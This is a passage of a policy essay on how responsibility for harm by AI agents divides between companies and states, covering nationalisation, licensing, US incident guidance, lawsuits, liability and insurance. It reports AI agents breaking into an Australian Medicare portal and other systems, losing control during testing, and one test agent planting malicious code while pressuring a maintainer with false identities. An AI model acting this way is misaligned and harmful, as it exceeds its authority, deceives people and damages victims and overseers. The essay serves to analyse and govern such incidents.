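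Ownership could make a government less candid. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) objects that a state with half the shares would have an overriding financial interest in propping up their value. Such a government would lose money whenever one of its companies admitted to an expensive breach. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any fall in value, but the public fund would still pay smaller dividends.

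### A government project

In a 2024 memo called "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether America needed a Manhattan Project for AI, and he expected them to decide that it did. Kim describes a milder idea that draws on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Congress created it in the 1930s, after rejecting Henry Ford's offer to buy the government's plants and lease its dam at Muscle Shoals. Today's advocates want the government to help manage computing capacity, electricity and data, along with models for sensitive fields such as national defence.

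A government laboratory would be an organ of the state, so the United States would be legally responsible for what the laboratory's agents did. If one of those agents had entered the Medicare portal, the intrusion would legally have been an act of the United States.

Governments often avoid taking responsibility for harm caused by their own technology. In 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for harm done by fallout from the Bikini test, but it called the money a goodwill payment and accepted no legal liability. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. It spread using a hacking tool that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and that unknown hackers had stolen and published. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack and has never publicly accepted responsibility for losing the tool.

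Secrecy would make this worse. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion late, but a classified laboratory might have treated it as a state secret, or as a useful way into a foreign network.

### Licences and inspectors

Under compulsory licensing, companies would keep their models but need the government's permission to train or release the most powerful ones. Officials or approved outsiders would work inside the laboratories, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

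Several AI companies now ask for something close to this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei published a second essay on the pace of frontier AI development. He suggested that Congress consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

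David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but businesses with many small custom models can't. A law could exempt small models, but safety advocates say these can also be dangerous, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

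The threshold also determines which harms regulators would act on. According to Ackerman, Anthropic is promoting a draft bill under which regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach was far below both figures.

Licensing would let officials see what the companies were doing and intervene, so the United States could no longer claim not to know when an ally complained, although a company's acts would still not become the state's. A licence could also require the company to warn any foreign government within 72 hours if an agent entered that government's systems. The November proposals, as Axios described them, included no such requirement, although it would be easy to add.

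### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use it against Anthropic in early 2026. Courts can limit such powers. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

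Emergency powers would be useful if an agent were spreading through foreign networks and only its developer knew how to shut it down. But Congress wrote these laws to protect the United States, so other countries would benefit only when a president wanted them to. The laws would strengthen the American government without giving foreigners any new right to demand an answer. However, if the president took command of a company, whatever it did on his orders would count as an act of the United States.

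### Objections to public control

Thierer warns that government control of communications technology has often threatened competition and free speech. A government that controlled the best AI systems could use them to watch its own citizens, and no private company would be able to refuse. Advocates can answer that an uncontrolled oligopoly is no safer, and that Sanders's plan at least gives both parties in Congress a say in who votes the shares, though a president still chooses from the list of candidates. The objection is strongest against ownership and a government project, and weaker against licensing, because several companies would keep their own models and could take the regulator to court.

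A national project might also speed up military rivalry, since Beijing would probably see it as a weapons programme and start one of its own. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, describes a milder version already under way, in which the growing rivalry between the United States and China leads governments to try to secure their own technology and leaves them less room to cooperate. Supporters of public control reply that only governments can negotiate limits and admit foreign inspectors. The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the superpowers agreed to limit their long-range missiles only in 1972.

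Thierer's other main complaint is that officials would choose which firms and technical ideas deserved support, a choice he thinks markets make better. The government could still hire outside expertise, as it did at Hanford and at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which the University of California managed for more than sixty years. It is less clear that today's researchers would stay. Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. People with those worries might welcome a regulator but refuse to work for the Pentagon. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a military contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let it lapse.

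### Stopping, directing and knowing

When people say that a government controls a company, they may mean that it can stop the company, can direct it, or knows what the company is doing. A health inspector can close a restaurant but can't choose the menu, and her power to close it is useless if nobody tells her that customers are ill.

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list many ways for a state to stop or slow an AI company, including imposing fines, restricting exports, withholding chips, and cutting off electricity or publicly owned computing power. It is harder for a state to get technical knowledge from the company, because a company with a closed model can keep its training data, methods and computing needs secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

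These kinds of control lead to different responsibilities. A government that knows about a danger and can stop it is responsible for letting it continue. When officials direct a particular operation closely enough, the operation becomes the state's own act, regardless of who built the software. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, an American model, to attack about thirty organisations. If that is right, China is responsible for the attacks. A government that learns of an intrusion should at least warn the victim, even if it is too late to stop the attack. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can still be at fault for never requiring companies to report them.

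### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mainly about who decides how the military uses Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

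Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed on 27 February 2026. Philipp Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* recounts that Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials had previously reserved for firms from adversary countries, such as Huawei. That evening Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Wroe observes that OpenAI claimed to have secured the same safeguards the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

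Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, writes that Hegseth's statement was so broad that it could only have been an attempt to destroy Anthropic. She adds that within hours of it, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of the company's tools. The United States is responsible for how its forces use such tools.

The Pentagon had made the designations under two procurement laws, one for military purchasing and another, passed in 2018, for federal purchasing more widely. Anthropic challenged both. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under the military law was unlawful because the government was punishing the company for criticising the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

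Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to block work that the department thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that he did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but other agencies may still buy it.

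After seven months, the government had established that it could refuse to buy Claude. It had not made Anthropic change Claude, and it had not tested the Defense Production Act, the one power it had threatened to use to force a change. The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about nationalisation. Supporters can point out that a private company tried to decide what an elected government could do with a military tool, while opponents can point out that the government, as Lin found, responded by retaliating against a critic.

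### The order that cut off the world

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, two of its most capable models, and presented the order as an export control. Anthropic knows roughly where its users are but not what passports they hold (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026, *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*). So within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

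Researchers and clinicians in Australia lost access without warning. The order's legal basis was uncertain because some experts doubted that export controls apply when foreigners abroad use a model hosted on an American server. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected Washington to rewrite the rules if a court found that they did not apply. The interruption was temporary, and Anthropic released a newer version of Fable on 1 September. France announced another €655 million for its own AI capabilities, citing the shutdown as a reason.

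The order showed how much power the American government can have to stop a company, even on doubtful legal ground. It also showed that officials can have this power without knowing what companies' AI systems are doing. They were able to cut off Australians from one American company's model in an afternoon. Six days later, an agent from another American company, OpenAI, broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and nothing suggests that American officials knew it was there.

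### A voluntary accord and a task force

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord, which commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The task force must report within 120 days, by early February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but does not list foreign governments.

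Clayton said the task force's first meeting set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The meeting also created committees on incident reporting, infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The task force's charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Democrats who think a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan, said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

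In a television interview on 17 October, Clayton said of companies whose AI hacks other people's websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The immediate example was the American company Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

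The visa case suggests that the government can direct a company informally once it knows about a problem and cares about the victim. No public record shows an American official telling OpenAI to do the same for Services Australia. In his remark, Clayton assigned responsibility to the company and spoke of what "the American people" want from their government, but he did not say what the government owes when the victim is abroad.

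### Guidance on control incidents

On 16 October three federal agencies published the most detailed American advice so far on AI agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing. They were the NSA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices and defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set. The Medicare breach would probably meet this definition.

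NIST, the NSA and CISA have issued voluntary incident practices for companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise companies to give AI agents access only to approved parts of a network, prepare ways to shut them down, and keep the evidence when something goes wrong. They also say senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run starts or resumes. Companies should work with affected parties, share technical details with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible.

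The definition leaves out an important group of cases. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent following hidden instructions planted by an attacker counts as instructed, so its actions are not a control incident. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but it matters much less to a hospital whose records an agent has corrupted.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* stresses that the practices create no legal duty to report. It proposes that countries share a short standard record of what an agent was supposed to do, what it did instead, how its operator contained it and whom it affected. It cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure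 its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute found no resulting harm and publicly disclosed its own role in the episode.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Ariel Parnes, 2026) argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a little unfair to the agencies that advised companies to contact affected parties, but the advice is voluntary, so victims can't enforce it.

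If companies follow the guidance, the American government will know much more than it did in the summer, and that will increase its responsibility. Suppose a company tells the NSA that its AI agent has broken into a foreign ministry. The United States could no longer say it was unaware, and the ministry would have a good claim to a warning. But the NSA also spies on foreign governments, and the report might show it a way into the ministry's systems. If other countries are to trust the arrangement, it would be better to send such reports to a civilian agency.

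### After the midterm elections

Axios found that by early December the United States had passed no new AI law and begun no real enforcement. The November 2026 elections may change that. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. They would need 290 and 67 votes to override a presidential veto, so he thinks a strong standalone AI law will be hard to pass. He suggests that compulsory incident reporting to Congress has a better chance because it may appeal to both parties.

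Wiblin also thinks the Chinese government is quite possibly stealing American companies' models, which would give it fuller access to them than the American government has. Bradford would attribute the American government's weaker position to a lack of will, since states can coerce even the largest technology companies. She writes that American firms have so far escaped binding rules by presenting themselves as indispensable in the race with China.

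### China's hold on its laboratories

The best-known Chinese laboratories are private in form. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up with outside investors, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. The Chinese state has much more power over all three than the American government has over OpenAI.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators may inspect providers and demand explanations of their training data. Bradford notes that China wants its AI industry to grow without weakening censorship or the Communist Party's control, a goal that limits what companies can use to train their models. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations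 to cooperate with the intelligence services. Companies must also provide the necessary conditions for Party branches to operate.

The Chinese state also exerts control through fines and shareholdings. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. In January 2023 a state-backed fund took a 1 per cent golden share in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries.

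One case shows how far the Chinese state expects companies to keep it informed. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component that businesses use worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. Many security specialists would say the engineer was right to first tell the people who could fix the flaw.

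There is less public evidence that Beijing directs Chinese AI companies' work, and too little to show that it directs their daily research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures forced it back to Nvidia's. Officials could influence the company's choice of supplier, but the technical problems limited that influence. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Later that year a White House memo made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which denied it.

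China's control also has gaps. The 2023 rules do not cover research that a company has not offered to the public, so an internal training run like OpenAI's in June could fall outside them. All three companies have published the parameters of leading models, and the Chinese government cannot recall a model once people abroad have downloaded it.

With this much power over its companies, China can't convincingly claim that their conduct is not its concern. It would have a strong duty to stop a dangerous operation that it knew about. Legal attribution would still require proof that officials had directed the operation, but rival governments may not wait for it. If a DeepSeek agent went astray, many people in Washington would assume that Beijing had sent it, and Chinese officials would have to persuade them otherwise with records from a training run they might not have been monitoring.

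## How responsibility is lost between company and state

OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach, but no court or regulator has held it accountable, and no American official seems to have answered for the breach either. This looks like a responsibility gap, a harm or risk for which somebody should answer but nobody can properly be made to. Such gaps can arise because a machine did something that no person chose, or because several people or institutions each hold only part of the responsibility. It helps to distinguish these causes because a law that deals with unpredictable machines may do nothing about divided responsibility.

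### Machines that nobody fully controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

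One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from a building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can fairly reply that the lift has changed its own behaviour since it left the factory. Matthias added that a system which learns by trial and error has to make errors, and that an agent may act where its maker can't observe it, so the maker learns of a fault only much later. OpenAI's agent fits this description well, since it was still in training and nobody noticed the intrusion for almost two months.

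The argument is weak because a company controls whether and where to run the machine. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, because no simpler program could explore another planet or diagnose cancer where there is no pathologist. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why an experimental agent needs access to other people's live websites. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, makes a similar point about the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

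There is still a gap in the law on AI agents. In AFP's *When Rogue AI Launches A Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, pointed out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told AFP that a criminal case would have to show at least recklessness, and that he expected the gap to shrink as incidents accumulated.

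### Organisations in which nobody is to blame

Large organisations had trouble tracing responsibility long before they used machine learning. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that individuals can still be responsible. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it works for one person it works for everyone involved, and then nobody is responsible. AI companies use a version of this excuse when they say that a rival would have built the same model anyway. Thompson also holds an executive responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example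 because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. But he accepts that individual responsibility has a limit, since after a great oil spill investigators could add up everything each person did wrong and the total would still look small beside the damage.

The philosopher Philip Pettit went further in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), arguing that a company can be responsible for something when none of its members fully is. Suppose three directors will approve a test of a dangerous model only if its containment is secure, the monitoring works and staff could step in quickly. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions. They vote on each condition separately, and all three pass by two votes to one, so the company goes ahead with a test that every director would have rejected if deciding alone. Pettit worried that if we could blame only individuals, people would have an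 incentive to organise themselves so that no individual was to blame.

British law struggled to hold a company responsible after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in March 1987 and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty, which the law required for convicting the company.

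In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think both Thompson and Pettit concluded too quickly that individual responsibility falls short. They seem right about the three directors, each of whom could have objected to the voting procedure. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that morally blaming a corporation achieves nothing useful that other means could not, and conflicts with liberal values. Thompson's practical reply is that a court can fine an organisation or order it to pay compensation without deciding whether it is a moral agent, which would be enough for most victims.

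Most of what went wrong between company and state in the Medicare case had little to do with machine learning. If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into the portal while doing the same research, Matthias's responsibility gap would have closed, because the company would have answered for its employee. But the break-in would still not have been an act of the United States, American officials would still not have known about it, and Australia would still have had to wait for an email.

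### Five ways it happens

Under the law of attribution, a state is not normally responsible for what private parties do. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the attackers were apparently in Russia, so the Russians had "some responsibility to deal with this". Australia could ask roughly the same of Washington, and Biden had no better means of getting it from Moscow than Australia would have of getting it from Washington.

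Responsibility is also lost when the state doesn't know what the company knows. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September 2026, but OpenAI did not formally tell the government about the breach until about a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Authorities in OpenAI's home state may be little better informed. OpenAI has told the office of California's attorney general, who has subpoena powers, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents and sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The company may not know everything itself, since many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to congressional testimony described in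 CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

The law can make this ignorance worse. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that a company may avoid investigating a danger, or recording what it finds, because the record could later help someone prove negligence.

Sometimes each party waits for the other to act. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, the weather stayed calm for almost three days before a storm spread the oil. Exxon complained that the state and the Coast Guard had been slow to let it spray dispersant, and Alaskan officials replied that Exxon had too little of it. The AI incidents followed a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of a reporting law, Washington relied on a voluntary accord, and Australia's police had no formal report of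 a crime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, decided not to sue for now and asked lawmakers to deal with the problem. Each position is reasonable, but together they resulted in no enforcement for months.

A company can also be fully liable and still unable to pay. In July 2013 a runaway oil train exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. The American-owned railway had C$25 million of liability insurance and was bankrupt within weeks. Other companies connected with the shipment paid most of a settlement worth more than C$400 million, and governments paid for much of the clean-up. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to be careful, which is partly why Trout wants insurance to be compulsory for AI developers.

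Finally, victims abroad may find no court will hear them. Gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and India sued the parent company in New York, arguing that Indian courts were not equipped to handle the case. In 1986 an American judge sent the case back to India. Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had claimed. The company's former chairman died in 2014 without standing trial.

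Australia would find it easier to sue OpenAI, since foreign governments can sue in American courts and the company's staff and records are in California. An individual with a small claim is worse off. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He would have had to work out which country's courts and law applied, and the claim did not proceed.

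### A precaution that nobody has reason to buy

These mechanisms also work before any harm occurs. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets plans a training run that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, a fifth of it in the company's home country. The company could halve the risk by spending $5 billion on a precaution. Each party's expected saving is half a per cent of what it stands to lose.

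| | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| People in the home country | $400 billion | $2 billion |
| People in other countries | $1,600 billion | $8 billion |
| The world | $2,000 billion | $10 billion |

The company's loss is not added to the world's, because it consists of compensation to people who have already suffered the harm.

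The precaution would cost $5 billion and is worth twice that to the world. But it would save only $0.5 billion for the company and $2 billion for a government that counted only its own people's losses. Even if the two split the bill, they would spend about twice what they saved together. Foreigners would gain enough to pay for the whole precaution, but they would have to know about the training run, agree on who pays what and trust the company to do the work. They would also be rewarding the company for having endangered them.

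The example assumes that both parties care only about expected money, that everybody knows the probabilities, and that the company would lose everything it has but no more. It leaves out conscience, reputation and existing regulation, which might each lead a company to pay for the precaution anyway. It also leaves out competition, which discourages paying, since a rival that skips the precaution has $5 billion more to spend.

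The result changes if the numbers do:

- If the precaution costs less than $0.5 billion, the company has reason to buy it. Between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, only the home state does. Neither does between $2 billion and $10 billion, although the world would still gain.
- The company would have reason to pay if it had $1 trillion to lose. Several technology companies are worth more than that on the stock market, but their shares would collapse after such a disaster, so victims could never collect it.
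- The home state would have reason to pay if at least half the harm fell on its own people.
- If the original risk were 2.5 per cent, the home state would break even. The company would do so at 10 per cent.
- If the true risk is only 0.1 per cent, the precaution saves the world $1 billion and isn't worth buying. Nobody can measure such risks well, so a company that sincerely believes the lower figure will think its critics wasteful.

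A government might also pay more than the expected saving to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they insure their houses. With these numbers, that would justify little extra spending by the United States, because $400 billion is a little over 1 per cent of its annual national output. Deaths, or a harm that threatened the state, would weigh more heavily.

Governments could also bargain with one another. Suppose two countries each have such a company, and a fifth of the harm from either company would fall on each country. If both countries agreed to require the precaution, each would pay $5 billion and save $4 billion, so the deal would still not be worthwhile for either. If a third country in the same position joined, each would save $6 billion, which is more than it would pay. An agreement between the United States and China alone could therefore cost each side more than it saved, even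 if both kept it.

### The financial system before 2008

Something similar happened in international finance, where America's role became diluted. As Walt summarises in his review of *Special Responsibilities*, the United States was once central to the Bretton Woods system, the post-war arrangement of fixed exchange rates. Its economic weight later declined, and the world came to rely more on markets, private financial firms and informal networks.

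By the early 2000s, many of the rules for large banks came from the Basel Committee, a network of central bankers and supervisors whose standards have no legal force of their own. Its 2004 standards let the most sophisticated banks use their own models to help decide how much capital they needed. Investors and regulators relied on private rating agencies to judge which securities were safe. Also in 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission set up a voluntary scheme for supervising the five largest American investment banks. The Commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, admitted that "voluntary regulation does not work" when he closed the scheme in September 2008, after three of the five banks had failed or sold themselves to a rival.

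A unit of the insurance group AIG, run largely from London and Connecticut, had promised to cover other firms' losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt without setting aside enough money to pay. AIG's overall supervisor was a small American agency that mainly oversaw savings banks. When AIG ran out of cash, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Much of the money went to AIG's trading partners, including large French and German banks.

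So the United States bore backstop responsibility, partly for the benefit of foreigners, without having agreed to it in advance. It had therefore neither charged AIG for the protection nor supervised it as closely as a guarantor would. AIG eventually repaid the money, but a government could not count on repayment after an AI disaster, and central bank lending cannot end a pandemic or restore a ruined power grid.

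### The lawsuits so far

Most of the legal action over the 2026 incidents has come from people whose systems OpenAI's agents did not enter. A non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), brought the first case, over the Hugging Face attack. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and resources LASST itself spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

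OpenAI is contesting the case. It points to its published reports on the incidents, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. He cites the Australian breach among others.

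California followed on 16 November. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls this the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, perhaps because Florida's earlier filing also covers misleading advertising and the safety of children. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. It is asking for civil penalties and a court order to remove the danger. Local governments used the same nuisance law to make three paint companies pay $305 million in 2019 towards removing lead paint from homes.

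The California complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Two American states have therefore raised the breach of an Australian system in court. Australia has not, and its government does not expect OpenAI to face consequences. If California wins, the penalties will go to public funds in California, though an order for safer testing would protect Australians too. Nobody is suing on behalf of other targets. The National Law Review's article describes more than 16,500 scans that OpenAI agents ran against a United Nations website, an incident that Florida's filing does not mention.

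No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for any of these incidents. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that legal experts think liability is clear in some cases but much harder to establish when it depends on intent or knowledge.

### Making the company pay without proof of fault

Strict liability is the most direct answer to Matthias, because it doesn't depend on whether the company could have predicted what its machine would do. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add new activities. Legislators would probably have to extend it to AI.

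The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could not defend itself by saying that its AI model "acted on its own". If several developers contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A company that published its model's parameters would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, even if someone else had modified it.

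The bill would close the gap that comes from machine autonomy, and victims would no longer have to find out what went wrong inside the laboratory. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult if they never learn that an AI system was involved. The Medicare breach would fall far below the thresholds. Strict liability changes nothing in the example of the $5 billion precaution, because the company there already expects to lose everything it has. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that liability of any kind favours overconfidence, because the companies keenest to release a model will be those that think it safest, whether or not they are right.

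### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could give the company in the example a reason to take the precaution, which strict liability can't. If the law required the company to insure the full $2 trillion, a fair premium would be $20 billion. The precaution would cut the premium to $10 billion, so the company would willingly spend $5 billion on it. Tran points out that insurance can also pay victims before anyone establishes who in a long chain of suppliers was at fault.

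Nobody sells such a policy. To make the precaution worthwhile, the company's assets and insurance together would have to reach $1 trillion, so it would need $900 billion of cover. All the world's reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, had only around $700 billion of capital in 2025. Insurers also normally cap what they will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. They also mention critics who think insurers monitor their customers less than people claim. A legal requirement to hold this much cover would in practice ban the training run. That might be the right result, but a legislature should decide it openly rather than leave it to the insurance market.

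Insurance works well for smaller disasters. After the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, Canada required railways to have as much as C$1 billion in insurance, depending on how much dangerous cargo they carried, and made oil shippers pay into a fund for losses above that. Similar compulsory insurance for AI companies would cover harms of a few billion dollars and part of larger ones. It would not make any state answerable, and it would help foreign victims only if the policy covered them and a court would hear their claim.

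### The state as backstop

If the home state promised to compensate everyone for whatever the company could not pay, it would have to count foreigners' losses as its own. In the example, the state and its people would stand to lose $1.9 trillion. Halving the risk would reduce their expected loss by $9.5 billion, so the state would have good reason to insist on the $5 billion precaution. No other remedy changes the home state's calculation as much. The promise would also make attribution unnecessary, because the state would owe the money under the promise itself.

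Congress took a step in this direction after the *Exxon Valdez*. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the federal government responsible for ensuring that spills are cleaned up immediately. Shipowners are strictly liable up to a limit and must show that they can pay, and a fund financed mainly by a tax on oil covers costs they don't pay. But foreigners can claim only if a treaty allows it or their own country offers Americans a comparable remedy. An AI law with the same condition would exclude people in countries without such an arrangement.

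A backstop has other weaknesses. The company's own incentive remains $0.5 billion, so the state has to regulate the company or charge it for the guarantee. The state can't do either well if the company hides its incidents. A promise of $1.9 trillion, more than a quarter of what the US government spends in a year, would also be easy to break. Foreign governments would need a claims procedure agreed in advance, and probably some money already in the fund, before they relied on it.

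### Named overseers

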